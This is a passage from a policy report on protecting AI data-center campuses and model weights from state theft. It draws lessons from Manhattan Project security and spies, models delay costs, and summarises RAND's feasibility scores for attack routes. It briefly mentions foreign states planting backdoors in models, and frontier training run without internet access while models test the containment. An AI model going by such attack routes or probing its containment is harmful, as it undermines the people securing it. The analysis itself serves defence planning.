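| Cost through 1945 | $1.19 billion | $390 million | $74 million |
| First major result | Enough uranium for a bomb, July 1945 | First reactor running, September 1944 | Test explosion, July 1945 |

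The land and workforce figures for Oak Ridge come from an official history by the Manhattan District, the Army organization that ran the project. Its planners first expected a town of 13,000 people, but about 75,000 lived there by the summer of 1945. The town eventually had 12 schools and a 313-bed hospital. In August 1945 the site used 300 million kilowatt-hours of electricity, an average of about 400 megawatts, or two fifths of the reference campus's demand.

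According to the National Park Service's *About Hanford*, the Army and its contractor DuPont recruited nearly 100,000 workers for Hanford between 1943 and 1945. Wellerstein (2013), in *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?*, gives a peak of 125,310 employees for the whole project but estimates that about 485,000 people had worked on it by August 1945, almost four times the peak. In an average month, a fifth of Hanford's construction workers left, compared with 17 percent of construction workers and 6.6 percent of plant operating workers at Oak Ridge. Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* reports that turnover at Hanford fell substantially as pay, services and recreation improved.

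High turnover makes vetting harder because every replacement is another person to check. If builders came and went at Abilene as they did in the war, about 25,000 people would work there over the whole job, given its peak crew of 6,400. If one person in a thousand worked for a foreign intelligence service, as assumed earlier, about 25 of them would pass through the site, compared with about six in the peak crew.

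Permanent staff also leave, and at the turnover rate Oak Ridge had while operating, a campus with 520 vetted staff would have to clear about 410 replacements a year. Paying those replacements while they waited eight months for clearance would cost about $55 million. Turnover at a modern campus is probably lower, but a vetting office sized only for the number of jobs at the peak would still be too small.

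Wellerstein puts the cost of the whole Manhattan Project at $2 billion, or around $30 billion in 2012 prices. That is roughly the cost of one or two reference campuses.

### Fences, guards and undercover agents

Everyone over 12 needed a pass, badge or tag to enter Oak Ridge. Guards could search any person or car for weapons, explosives and radio transmitters. By late 1943, about 20,000 cars entered and left every day, so the guards can't have searched most of them thoroughly.

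The Oak Ridge guard force grew from two people in February 1943 to 1,000 by the end of that summer. The force guarded the plants during construction, directed traffic and did ordinary police work. At the end of 1946, when the population had fallen to about 42,000, the site still had 619 guards and police, not counting those inside the plants.

Los Alamos was a military post with much denser protection. The Department of Energy's *Military Police* reports that the Los Alamos guard force grew from about 200 in April 1943 to a wartime high of 495. Wellerstein puts employment there at a couple of thousand at most, so there was roughly one guard for every four employees. The reference campus would have 180 guards in the middle case and 420 in the high case.

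An outer fence at Los Alamos enclosed the whole community. An inner fence, nine and a half feet high with an alarm and 159 floodlights, surrounded the main laboratories. Scientists started work before builders had finished the inner fence, so until the end of 1943 half the guards stood inside it, covering the gaps and certain buildings. After that, the guards could enter the laboratory area only to escort uncleared visitors, because they had no security clearances.

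A modern campus could copy that rule. Guards make up about a third of the 520 people in the hardened-halls estimate, and they would need less vetting if they never entered a hall. Technicians or inspectors would then have to do the searches inside.

The Army also looked for spies among its own workers. The National Counterintelligence Center's *Security and the Manhattan Project* describes 11 branch offices across the country, listening posts, and agents who posed as hotel clerks, electricians and gamblers. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 “Leaks”* (2014), the agents handled more than 1,500 cases of leaked information, about 100 of suspected espionage, and about 200 of suspected sabotage. Most of the leaks seem to have been accidental. In one case, agents investigated Southern clergymen who had preached about the energy in uranium-235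 and traced the sermons to a harmless pamphlet from a Bible college.

The Manhattan Project put speed ahead of vetting when the two conflicted. General Leslie Groves, who commanded the project, ordered that J. Robert Oppenheimer be cleared to direct Los Alamos despite his past Communist associations, because Groves considered him essential. Groves later wrote that completing the bomb took priority over everything else, including clearance decisions. An AI laboratory that badly wants a particular researcher would also be tempted to override its vetting.

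The agents found no sabotage they could trace to an enemy, although it was often hard to tell sabotage from bad workmanship. When the first large magnets failed at Oak Ridge's electromagnetic plant, engineers had to take one apart to learn that the manufacturer had let in rust and dirt. Someone, probably a disgruntled employee, also drove nails through the covering of vital power cables and was never identified.

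Hanford's worst interruption of this kind came in March 1945, when a Japanese balloon bomb hit a power line many miles from the site and the surge briefly shut down all three reactors. A gigawatt campus also depends on distant power lines, which more guards at its gates would not protect.

### What did security cost?

Guards were probably a very small part of the project's $2 billion cost. At the end of 1946, Oak Ridge's police department had 153 people and expected to spend about $350,000 a year, or $2,300 per person, mostly on pay. If the whole project had employed 5,000 guards, five times the Oak Ridge force of 1943, for two and a half years at that rate, they would have cost about $29 million, or 1.5 percent of the total. Even three times as many would have cost less than 5 percent. These estimates leave out fences, investigators and censors.

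Isolation cost more. Building the town of Oak Ridge and the roads, water and power lines around it cost $107 million, and the company that ran the town spent about $45 million more than it took in through 1946. Together, these were about 7 percent of the $2.19 billion the project had spent by then. A reader quotes that total from an official history in a comment on Wellerstein's article. The planners chose a remote site partly for secrecy, but also for cheap land, plenty of electricity and water, and hills to contain radiation hazards.

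An AI campus near an existing city avoids most of the cost of building a town. A developer who chose remote land for security would have to house thousands of construction workers and would probably find it harder to keep them.

### Keeping the purpose secret

Groves called the division of knowledge "the very heart of security". Each person was to know only what the job required. Staff split up the plant blueprints so that no one could work out the whole design from one set. Suppliers had to make equipment in one place and assemble it in another, and plant managers divided their orders for raw materials among several firms. Workers at the electromagnetic plant heard a plausible but false account of what they were making.

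Outside the sites, censors read about 370 newspapers and 70 magazines. In June 1943 the government asked editors and broadcasters not to mention atomic energy, uranium or a list of related subjects. Officials briefed three House leaders in February 1944 and four senators that June, and congressional leaders then got the money approved without telling most members what it was for.

Some information still leaked. The Nuclear Museum quotes a wartime newspaper report that named Los Alamos, described it as a carefully guarded city and identified Oppenheimer as the man in charge. But most workers did not learn what they had been making until the United States dropped the first bomb.

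Scientists disliked compartmentalization because it slowed their work. The physicist Leo Szilard told Congress that the project could have had bombs 18 months earlier without it, because researchers in separate compartments had failed to see that the project could obtain enough uranium-235. Szilard was one of the system's fiercest critics, and nobody can test his claim. But Edward Condon, another physicist, left Los Alamos after about a month because of the security rules. James Franck, who accepted that the Army had to be strict, said the Army had paid a "stiff price" in wasted talent and time.

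The SL5 draft could cause similar delays if its rules keep researchers from looking directly at the weights or discussing results across teams. A delay of even a few months would cost a laboratory far more than it spends on guards.

### Four spies with valid badges

The best-known spies all had real jobs on the project. Three of them worked at Los Alamos.

| | Job | What he passed on | When investigators identified him |
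|---|---|---|---|
| Klaus Fuchs | Physicist in the British team; at Los Alamos from August 1944 | Detailed design of the plutonium bomb | 1949; arrested in 1950 |
| Theodore Hall | Physicist; at Los Alamos from early 1944 | Description of the plutonium bomb | 1950; never charged |
| David Greenglass | Army machinist; at Los Alamos from August 1944 | Sketches of parts for the bomb's explosive lenses | 1950; arrested that year |
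| George Koval | Army radiation-safety technician; at Oak Ridge from August 1944, then Dayton, Ohio | Information on making plutonium and polonium | 1950s, after he had left the country |

Fuchs began passing secrets in 1941, while he was working on Britain's bomb research. The National Counterintelligence Center dates his first delivery to June 1945, which is too late. The Americans admitted him because the British vouched for him. A campus shared by several companies would run the same risk if each accepted the others' technicians without checking them.

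Theodore Hall was 18 when he arrived at Los Alamos. He approached Soviet contacts on his own initiative months later, while on leave in New York, so no background check at hiring could have revealed the plan. American codebreakers later identified him from Soviet messages, but the government did not want to reveal in court that it could read them. The public learned of his spying only in the 1990s.

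Koval was born in Iowa, moved to the Soviet Union with his parents, and came back as an officer of Soviet military intelligence. The US Army then drafted him and assigned him to Oak Ridge. His job measuring radiation took him into many buildings, so the division of knowledge limited him less than it limited most workers. Repair technicians on an AI campus need similar freedom of movement. Koval returned to the Soviet Union in 1948, and few people outside the intelligence services knew what he had done until Russia honored him in 2007.

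Compartmentalization worked for the hundreds of thousands of people who had little to steal, but it was least effective for the small group who knew the most. It limited what Greenglass could give away, since he knew only the parts that his shop made. His sketches were also crude. Fuchs needed to understand the whole bomb to do his job, so compartmentalization did little to restrain him.

Investigators did catch other spies. In February 1943 the FBI and the Army's Western Defense Command learned that the Soviets were getting information from the laboratory at Berkeley, about four months after a Communist official had urged an employee to stay there and collect it. In Chicago, a Soviet agent had already obtained considerable technical information by the time the FBI found out in April 1944. These successes may have made the Army too confident. According to the Federation of American Scientists,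 a page of the official history that the government released in 2014 wrongly claimed that spies had passed on nothing substantial. A laboratory that has detected no theft for several years could also be wrong to assume that nothing substantial has been stolen.

### How good is the comparison?

The wartime schedule is encouraging. Hanford's first reactor started up about 18 months after the builders arrived, while Abilene's first building took 15 months. Oak Ridge was about 75 times the size of Abilene's 800 acres, and the Army had far more people to check there. If the Army could fence, patrol and issue passes for a site that large, a developer can do the same for a single campus.

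We can learn little from this about the most expensive parts of state-level protection, though. The Oak Ridge plants had no shielding against electronic eavesdropping. The workforce that built them lost 17 percent of its members every month, so few of the builders can have had anything like a modern Top Secret clearance. The sites are good evidence that a project can have perimeter security and still be built quickly, but not that cleared crews could finish 32 shielded halls on a commercial schedule.

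Private companies did much of the work on the Manhattan Project, as they do on AI campuses. Turner Construction, which is building Meta's campus in Louisiana, ran the town of Oak Ridge through a subsidiary. But the wartime companies worked for a single owner, the government. Army inspectors checked how they stored documents and hired staff, and reviewed what they told investors. At Abilene, OpenAI would have to negotiate the right to make such checks with Oracle, Crusoe and their suppliers, any of which could refuse. A group of companies could gain similar control by writing one set of security rules into every contract before construction starts.

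Private laboratories could not copy the Army's wartime powers. After the Berkeley laboratory dismissed its suspected spies, the Army drafted some of them and gave them harmless posts where it could keep watching them. After the Chicago laboratory dismissed an officer, the Army confiscated secret papers from his baggage and sent him to the Pacific. A private laboratory can dismiss a suspect, but the suspect can take any research secrets to another employer or country. Even the Army's powers did not stop workers from quitting.

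The wartime sites also had the advantage that few outsiders knew what they were for. A gigawatt campus can't be kept secret, because anyone can count its chillers in satellite images and its owners announce its size to investors. Project leaders found no German or Japanese espionage against the bomb during the war, but the Soviet Union was already collecting information by early 1943, before most of the plants existed. Secrecy about the sites therefore gave little protection against the kind of adversary that SL5 is meant to stop.

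The most important difference between the Manhattan Project sites and an AI campus is what a thief can carry away. Fuchs could memorize the essentials of the bomb and write them down later. The Soviet Union still had to build its own plants, which by some estimates took 600,000 people, and it did not test a bomb until August 1949. Nobody can memorize the weights of a model with 5 trillion parameters, so searches, locked racks and limits on outgoing data can protect weights better than they could protect the design of a bomb. But if these defenses fail once, the loss is much faster. A single 800-gigabit network port could send out the 5-terabyte model in 50 seconds, and the thief could run it on a quarter of a rack.

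Like enriched uranium and unlike the bomb design, model weights are bulky enough to guard. No known wartime spy carried off enough uranium or plutonium for a bomb. But an inspector can detect missing uranium by weighing what remains, and no similar check works for weights because a thief can copy them and leave the originals in place. The closest equivalent of what Fuchs stole is a laboratory's research methods, which also fit in a person's head. The record of Los Alamos is a strong reason to doubt that fences and guards will be enough to protect those methods.

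### AI data centers on Energy Department land

The Department of Energy, which now owns the Oak Ridge reservation, wants AI companies to build there. In July 2025 it chose four of its properties for data centers and power plants: Oak Ridge, Idaho National Laboratory, Paducah in Kentucky and Savannah River in South Carolina. Only Oak Ridge dates from the Manhattan Project. Private companies would lease the land and pay for what they build.

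The department had earlier aimed for operations to start by the end of 2027. To meet that date at Abilene's pace of 15 months to the first building, a developer would have had to break ground by about the end of September 2026.

Federal land does not automatically come with a guarded perimeter. The government opened the town of Oak Ridge to the public in March 1949 and moved the checkpoints to the roads leading to the nuclear plants and laboratories. Those facilities still have guards, who protect uranium and government secrets. A data center elsewhere on the reservation would need its own fence, entrance guards, and an agreement about who responds to its alarms.

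Sharing guards would save a large campus little money. A neighboring government force might take over 16 of the 36 posts in the earlier estimate, including ten for responders, four for patrols and two in the alarm stations. At five guards per post and $313,000 per guard, that would save $25 million a year, less than 5 percent of the $530 million bill for hardened halls. The responders would also have to be within about 3.3 miles, the distance they can cover at 40 miles per hour in the five minutes that the SL5 draft allows. The reservation is large enough that a data center could be farther away than that.

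A small inference building could gain much more, since guarding makes up most of its yearly cost. It could also fit inside an existing guarded area, which an 800-acre campus probably could not.

For a large campus, the department's security specialists may be more valuable than its guards. The department has experience approving secure rooms and checking them for leaking signals, and a private developer would struggle to find that experience elsewhere. A lease could require those specialists to review the design and inspect each hall, even if the tenant's models are not classified.

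## How much delay would protection cause, and would developers accept it?

Protection might delay each building by about a month if the developer plans it before breaking ground, but the first building could be eight months late if planning starts only when construction does. Leaving the finished reference campus idle costs about $560 million a month, slightly more than protecting its halls for a year. Developers have shown they will pay extra to build faster, so the delay is more likely to deter them than the cost of protection.

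### How fast do companies build?

Epoch AI counts a project as started when land clearing is first visible, and as operating when there are signs that a finished building has power and cooling. By that measure, the largest American campuses took between eight months and almost three and a half years to start operating.

| Campus | Land clearing | First operation | Months | IT power at first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
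| Colossus 2, Tennessee | February 2025 | October 2025 | 8 | 239 MW |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas | May 2024 | September 2025 | 16 | 103 MW |
| New Carlisle, Indiana | February 2024 | June 2025 | 16 | 398 MW |
| Fairwater Atlanta, Georgia | April 2023 | October 2025 | 30 | 321 MW |
| Fairwater, Wisconsin | July 2023 | April 2026 | 33 | 369 MW |
| Prometheus, Ohio | April 2022 | September 2025 | 41 | 76 MW (October) |

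Campuses take longer to reach full size. Epoch AI estimates that New Carlisle needed another 16 months to go from 398 to 1,037 megawatts. Colossus 2 was much faster, reaching 946 megawatts of IT power less than 16 months after land clearing, according to Epoch AI.

Colossus 2 was quick partly because xAI started with an existing building. *xAI's Colossus 2* (Ontiveros, Patel and Zhou, 2025) reports that the company bought a million-square-foot warehouse in March 2025 and had about 200 megawatts of cooling on site by late August. It compares those six months with 15 for the companies at Abilene. The power came from gas turbines across the state line in Mississippi, many of them rented. xAI had used the same method for Colossus 1, which it built in 122 days inside an old Electrolux factory. *The Race for the Warm Shell*, an investor newsletter from Ambition Capital, notes that most of the first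 year on bare ground normally goes into grading, foundations, steel and the outer shell.

Buying an existing building to avoid construction work is poorly suited to a site that needs protection. Nobody controlled who poured the floor of an old factory or what they left in it, so the developer would need to build a separate shielded room on top of the slab. This is possible in a tall warehouse, but it adds back some of the construction work.

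Power can delay a site longer than security would. At Prometheus, Meta put up weatherproof tents to save time. According to Epoch AI's *Meta Prometheus*, 12 of them looked finished in August 2026 but had no power plant running to supply them. Epoch expected the first six to start by the end of November 2026 and conservatively put the other six at July 2028. A developer could spend almost two years on walls, alarms and inspections for the later six without delaying them, although tents are a poor starting point for a Red Zone.

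### Which security steps hold up the opening?

Most of the protection work can happen during ordinary construction. The table uses the durations estimated in earlier sections and assumes the developer hires enough people to work on several halls at once.

| Step | Time needed | Can it run in parallel? |
|---|---|---|
| Security plan and approval of the design | Several months | Yes, if it comes before the building contract |
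| Vetting guards, technicians and inspectors | About eight months | Yes, during construction |
| Fence, gates and alarm stations | Several months | Yes, during construction |
| Shielded floors, walls and ceilings | About two months per building | Mostly, but the racks have to wait |
| Sweep for hidden devices | Two weeks per hall | Only with work outside the hall |
| Shielding test, repairs and final approval | Two weeks per building if little is wrong (assumed) | Partly |
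| Keeping the best weights away until builders leave | More than a year at Abilene | No, though other work can use the halls |

The schedule is tightest between finishing the roof and bringing in the racks. Epoch AI usually assumes 150 days from a finished roof to first operation, which covers work on the interior, racks and network. It reports that Abilene's first racks arrived in June 2025, about three months before the first building was fully running. That would leave a crew about two months to build the shielded enclosures. Four halls have about 620,000 square feet of surface, so at the earlier rate of 100 square feet per worker per day, the job would need about 145 people. Abilene's buildings opened two months apart on average, so one such crew could move from building to building.

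The sweep and the final tests are harder to overlap with other work, because they can't start until the walls are finished, and the racks can't go in until the sweep is over. If a building's four halls go through them at the same time, the building opens about a month late.

Starting the security plan too late would cause more delay. Secure space usually takes 12 to 24 months to plan, build and accredit. Suppose Abilene's developer had begun that process for all 32 halls on the day it started clearing land, and the process had taken 24 months. The first building would have opened eight months late, the second five months late, and the third and fourth about a week late. The last four would have opened on time. Starting the process eight months earlier would have avoided the delay.

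A shortage of inspectors could cause more delay than any single step. At Abilene, a hall was ready about every two weeks. If inspectors could approve only one every four weeks, halls would open seven months late on average, and the last would open more than a year late. A second inspection team would prevent this backlog, which would otherwise cost the developer about $4 billion at the monthly cost worked out below.

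### What does a month of delay cost?

The calculation for the reference campus has two parts:

1. The computers cost $21 billion. If they lose their value evenly over an assumed five years, they lose $350 million a month whether or not anyone uses them.
2. The whole campus costs $31 billion. At the 8 percent interest used earlier, that money costs $207 million a month.

The total is $557 million a month. The campus's yearly cost of ownership is $7 billion. Subtracting about $0.5 billion for electricity that idle machines don't use leaves $6.5 billion, or about $540 million a month, which is close to the first figure.

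A developer that expects the delay can avoid most of this cost by taking delivery of the computers later. It would then pay interest only on the $10 billion of land, buildings and equipment, or $67 million a month.

| Delay to the whole campus | Computers already bought | Computers arrive after the delay |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | $0.6 billion | $0.07 billion |
| 3 months | $1.7 billion | $0.2 billion |
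| 6 months | $3.3 billion | $0.4 billion |
| 12 months | $6.7 billion | $0.8 billion |

If the computers are already on site, a delay of a little over five months costs as much as the $2.9 billion construction premium for hardened halls. That break-even point is less than two months with the low estimate of construction costs and almost ten with the high one. Starting the security plan too late at Abilene would have cost less than the premium, about $970 million, because only two of the eight buildings would have opened more than about a week late.

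These figures depend heavily on how fast the chips lose value. If the chips lost half their value in the first year, idling the campus would cost about $1.1 billion a month, and the break-even point would come in under three months. A more expensive campus would also lose more while idle. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) put the typical cost at $44 billion per gigawatt of servers, including $30 billion for computing hardware. At that price, a site with a gigawatt of servers would lose about $790 million a month.

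Postponing the chips also leaves the company without their computing power during the delay, a loss the table does not include. Since August 2024, the record for the largest AI data center has doubled about every seven months, according to Epoch AI. A campus that would have matched the record on its planned opening date would have about 74 percent of the record if it opened three months late, and 55 percent if it opened six months late. Between June 2025 and May 2026, no record lasted longer than four months, so even a short delay could prevent a site from ever being the largest.

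A developer rarely depends on one campus. Epoch AI tracks 99 AI data centers with a total of 15.7 gigawatts of IT power, and the reference campus would have about 5 percent of that. Developers can also rent capacity from competitors, as Anthropic does with part of SpaceXAI's Colossus 2. If a company's protected halls were three months late, it could keep training elsewhere, but at less protected sites.

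### Why would a racing company underinvest?

In an essay for the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, Nevo gives two reasons to expect companies to spend too little on security. First, much of the harm from a theft or a planted flaw falls on other people. If a foreign state hides a backdoor in a model and saves it for use in a war, the company's peacetime profits don't suffer. Second, a company that invests heavily in security while its rivals don't will fall behind them.

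A made-up example shows how much the first reason can matter. Suppose a theft would do $50 billion of damage to the country but cost the model's owner only $5 billion, because the owner keeps the original and most of its customers. If protection lowers the chance of theft by 20 percentage points, it is worth $10 billion to the country and $1 billion to the company. A three-month delay with the computers on site costs $1.7 billion, excluding construction. The company would refuse the protection, even though the country would gain far more than the company would lose.

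The second reason applies more to time than to money. Protecting the halls adds about 8 percent to the yearly cost of the campus, and developers already pay similar premiums to open sooner. At least three of OpenAI's seven Stargate sites will make their own electricity from gas instead of waiting for a grid connection, and at least six will recirculate their cooling water, partly to calm local opposition. Epoch AI expects these choices to save time but raise costs.

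A rule that delayed every American developer equally would not put any of them at a disadvantage to the others, but Chinese laboratories would not have to follow it. The United States currently has a wide lead in computing. If the site at Horinger has 7 percent of the computing capacity of the largest American site, and Chinese sites grow as fast as the world's largest site has, China is about 27 months behind by this measure. A three-month delay would use up a small part of that lead, while a single theft could give a Chinese laboratory a model that took all of the extra computing to make.

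We can learn little about total computing by comparing one site with another, and a developer would object that its real rival is another American company a few weeks behind. That is a good argument against acting alone, but a much weaker one against a rule that applies to every competitor from the same date.

### Start now, or wait until it is needed?

Thiergart and colleagues want laboratories to start the slow work now so that SL5 is still possible by 2028 or 2029. Buildings, chips and staff vetting take years, so a laboratory cannot put them in place quickly once its model turns out to be dangerous. The group also says it wants to respect competitive pressure and the need for speed, so it asks laboratories to be able to switch to SL5 but lets them decide when. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* gives the target as three to six months from the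 decision, slightly more ambitious than the draft's six months. It also says that, on the current path, SL5 will probably not exist by the time AI can automate AI research.

Build times support this urgency. A campus that broke ground in January 2027 and was built at Abilene's pace would have its first building running in May 2028 and its last in June 2029. Five other Stargate sites should be complete at the end of 2028, and construction at most of them began before the SL5 draft appeared in March 2026. If OpenAI wants SL5 at those sites in 2028, their developers will have to change the designs during construction or rebuild finished halls.

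The six-month switch also requires more preparation than it may seem to. A government-style investigation takes about eight months, so the company would need its vetted crew before it decided to switch. The shielded floors, which would cost about $320 million for the reference campus, would also have to be in place by then.

Nevo also favors creating the option without using it immediately, through a two- to three-year national effort to develop better chips, software, vetting and facilities that companies or the government could adopt when the need became clear. Nevo argues that having the option does not by itself slow AI down. This is true of research and pilot sites, but only partly true of a commercial campus, where someone has to pay for the extra floor, leave room for the vestibules and choose builders more carefully before anyone knows whether the protection will be needed.

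The government would own the plan's full-scale sites, and private partners would help run them, as at the Department of Energy's laboratories. Nevo expects the sites to need tens of billions of dollars. One protected reference campus would cost about $34 billion, so that budget might build one or two. The same $34 billion could instead cover the construction premium at about a dozen private campuses, but the government would have less control over how they are run.

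Others want sites to be secure from the start, including Harris and Harris, who run the consultancy Gladstone AI. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, called for data centers cut off from outside networks and guarded like the most secure military bases in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He argues that a lead over China is worth little if China can steal the models behind it. A developer who accepts this should count time spent on security as part of keeping the lead.

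Sceptics think a developer that followed such rules would in effect shut itself down. They have a strong case if the developer applied the SL5 draft to all its work. It would have to stop selling its best model over the internet and stop letting researchers work interactively with the weights, and many foreign employees might wait a long time for approval. A company that depends on sales to the public could not survive long under those restrictions.

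The draft's answer is that a laboratory close to automating its own research will get more and more of its model's value from internal use. That makes sense for a company with years of funding and a model it does not intend to sell, but it does not help a company that must earn money from the model to pay for its chips. Such a company could still protect the halls where it trains and studies its most dangerous models, and sell access to weaker ones from ordinary halls. It would lose some income and its researchers would work more slowly, but it would not have to close.

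Some people inside the laboratories take the idea seriously. The SL5 draft thanks OpenAI's chief information security officer and Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer for their contributions. It also says that being thanked does not imply endorsement, and neither company committed itself to SL5 by contributing.

### What have developers promised?

In 2025 the leading laboratories promised far less security than they would need against states. According to Nevo, Google DeepMind planned only SL2 for models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties. SL2 is too low to stop criminal syndicates, let alone states. DeepMind's framework recommended higher levels for models that could speed up or automate AI research. Nevo also reports that OpenAI named no concrete security measures or benchmarks for models that made biological or chemical terrorism significantly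 more likely.

Anthropic applied its ASL-3 safeguards to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. The ASL-3 security standard aimed to protect the model's weights from most attackers, including criminal groups, but did not cover sophisticated insiders or state programs that could pose a serious threat.

All three companies left themselves room to respond to rivals:

- **Google DeepMind** wrote in its February 2025 framework that its adoption of the measures might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones.
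- **OpenAI** wrote in April 2025 that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first check that the risk had really changed, and would say publicly that it was making the adjustment.
- **Anthropic** kept a similar exception in its 2025 policy. In February 2026 it rewrote the policy to separate what it would do regardless of competitors from what it thought the whole industry should do.

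These clauses are understandable, because a company that stops while others carry on may do little to reduce the overall danger. But they make the promises weakest in a close race, when a foreign state would have the most to gain from a theft. They also suit construction poorly, because the floor of a data hall has to be built correctly before the first rack arrives and can't be changed as quickly as a rule about software.

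### What has the US government done?

The White House's July 2025 AI Action Plan called for new technical standards for high-security AI data centers. Under the plan, these sites, intended mainly for military and intelligence work, must resist the most capable states. The plan assigned the task to the Defense Department, the intelligence agencies, the National Security Council and NIST, but set no budget or deadline.

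Construction has moved much faster than the standards. American Security Project's *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (2026) reports that more than $500 billion went into new AI data centers in roughly the plan's first year. NIST published the first draft by Guo and Tomlinson at the end of that year and took comments until September 25, 2026. The draft leaves buildings and staff to a separate initiative, so a developer building today still has no government standard to design to.

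Three efforts are on the agenda of NIST's July 2026 workshop: the SL5 draft, a RAND standard for SL3, and a framework from the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. RAND's standard, two levels below SL5, would be much easier for companies to adopt soon, but it would not protect them against the states that the Action Plan refers to.

Congress has acted mostly through defense procurement. The defense authorization act for fiscal 2026, which became law in December 2025, requires the Defense Department to write a framework for the cyber and physical security of the AI systems it buys, and to include that framework in its contracts. The act also directs the National Security Agency to write guidance on protecting AI from theft and sabotage. Neither measure requires a developer to protect a campus that does no government work.

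NIST's draft is also voluntary, but *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* notes that earlier NIST publications became contract requirements and expects that this one might too. A contract requirement would partly solve the race problem for developers who want government customers, because their competitors for that work would face the same rule. But it would do so only if it came before construction. A campus that starts in 2027 without one will probably be finished, or nearly so, by the time an agency writes the rule into a contract, and the company would then have to choose between an expensive rebuild and losing the work.

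## Is physical protection the main obstacle to state-level security?

Physical protection is probably not the main obstacle today, because a foreign state can get into most AI companies more easily through their software, suppliers or staff. It could become the main obstacle around 2029, because a company that has fixed its other weaknesses by then will still be using buildings designed in 2027.

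Here, "main obstacle" means a binding constraint, which is a measure whose absence would let an attacker in even if the company had put all the others in place. A company can have several binding constraints because an attacker needs only one way in. For example, RAND warns that extra spending against malicious code does not make up for a gap in the defenses against break-ins or recruited spies.

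As a made-up example, suppose a state has four independent ways to steal a model: software flaws, tampered equipment, recruited staff and physical intrusion. Each has a 50 percent chance of working, and good protection against it cuts that to 5 percent. The chance that at least one works is one minus the chance that all four fail.

| What the company protects against | Chance of theft |
|---|---|
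| Nothing | 94% |
| Physical intrusion only | 88% |
| Everything except physical intrusion | 57% |
| All four | 19% |

Protecting the buildings lowers the risk by about 6 percentage points if it is done first and by nearly 40 if it is done last. The $530 million a year that hardened halls cost in the middle case therefore reduces risk only a little for a company with weak software, but a lot for one that has fixed everything else. Order has the same effect on the other three defenses, since all four have the same numbers in the example.

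Attacks often combine several routes, so blocking one step can stop the whole operation. One example is Stuxnet, the software that sabotaged Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. According to press reports cited by RAND, the attackers set up several front companies to get one mechanic inside with a USB device, and attacked five suppliers beforehand. A guard who found the device might have stopped the operation.

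### How the experts scored each route

For its 2024 report, RAND interviewed 32 experts: 14 senior staff at leading AI companies (eight of them in information security), six government security specialists, six from the security industry, four independent AI experts and two specialists in insider threats. The experts estimated the feasibility of the 38 attack methods, though most commented on only a minority of them. RAND then showed them tentative scores to correct and held workshops where they could argue in person. The final scores are rough summaries of opinion.

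The table gives RAND's scores for the two strongest attackers. A score of 1 means a single operation has up to a 20 percent chance of success, and each further point adds 20 percentage points, so a 5 means more than 80 percent. A standard state operation has about 100 people, one year and up to $10 million, and the leading states can run more than 100 of these a year. The SL5 attacker is a top-priority operation with 1,000 people and up to $1 billion.

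| Kind of attack | Method | Standard operation | Top-priority operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical | Reaching sensitive machines in person | 3 | 4 |
| | Leaving infected devices for staff to plug in | 4 | 4 |
| | Getting at company devices elsewhere, such as in hotels | 4 | 5 |
| | Defeating electronic locks, cameras and alarms | 3 | 5 |
| | Breaking into tamper-resistant hardware | 2 | 3 |
| | Armed break-in | 2 | 4 |
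| | Military takeover | 1 | 2 |
| Signals and networks | Crossing into an isolated network | 2 | 4 |
| | Reading leaked signals | 2 | 3 |
| | Eavesdropping and wiretaps | 4 | 5 |
| Software | Finding and using an unknown flaw | 5 | 5 |
| Supply chain | Tampering with equipment, services or code | 5 | 5 |
| | Going through a vendor that has access | 3 | 4 |
| People | Bribing or threatening staff | 4 | 5 |
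| | Getting an agent hired | 3 | 5 |

The seven physical methods average 2.7 for a standard operation and 3.9 for a top-priority one. The four methods in RAND's category for running unauthorized code average 4.5 and 5, respectively. The three supply-chain methods average 4.3 and 4.7, and the five that work through people average 3.4 and 5. A state that can choose its method would therefore usually start with software or suppliers, and a very determined one would also recruit someone.

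These numbers describe an average technology company with only SL1 defenses, so they don't show which weakness would remain at a well-protected campus. A method also counts as successful if it brings the attacker closer to the weights, even when the theft needs further steps. The numbers also depend on whether the attacker would be willing to try, so armed break-ins may score low partly because they are hard to deny afterward.

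The score for leaked signals is only 3 even for the strongest attacker, meaning a 40 to 60 percent chance of success, and RAND reports especially wide disagreement about it. Yet shielded rack enclosures alone cost $140 million a year in the middle case, two and a half times as much as the guards. The risk is still far too high to ignore, but a developer should want better evidence before spending that much.

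The scores date from 2024, and the software scores are probably the most outdated. RAND marked seven methods as liable to change very rapidly, including social engineering and attacks on AI software, and none of them is in its physical category.

### Was SL5 possible?

In 2024, RAND said SL5 was not yet achievable. It did not think off-the-shelf products and standard practices could defend an internet-connected system against a determined, capable state. Several of the SL5 measures still had to be developed, even though RAND had left out any that needed new scientific research or might turn out to be infeasible. A company that wanted to serve customers from an SL5 system needed sealed modules that nobody had built. RAND also expected companies to need help from the national security agencies. Rethinking how data centers are built was one of several changes it said SL5 would demand. Some of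 the work might take years.

The experts agreed on most of what SL1 and SL2 should contain but were deeply divided about SL4 and SL5. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop any attacker, while others said no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. If the optimists are right, a campus needs locked doors and regular searches, and most of the $2.9 billion construction premium is unnecessary. If the pessimists are right, the premium buys some delay and a better chance of noticing a theft.

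The most controversial SL4 and SL5 measures were those that would hurt productivity, collaboration and company culture. For example, RAND's experts disagreed sharply about how many people should have access to the weights. Some insisted on limiting it to the low tens, while others thought such a large cut was unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified.

### What has changed by late 2026?

RAND's 2024 conclusion still holds for a full commercial campus, but RAND now says proven technologies are enough to build a small SL5 center that only runs finished models. Laboratories can also use the SL5 draft for planning, and Nvidia's newest chips encrypt data across a whole rack.

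Training networks are also becoming more isolated. In October, Campbell (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* that OpenAI had decided to end internet access for frontier models during training after a series of incidents. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, frontier training now runs without live internet access, and the company's strongest models continually test the containment.

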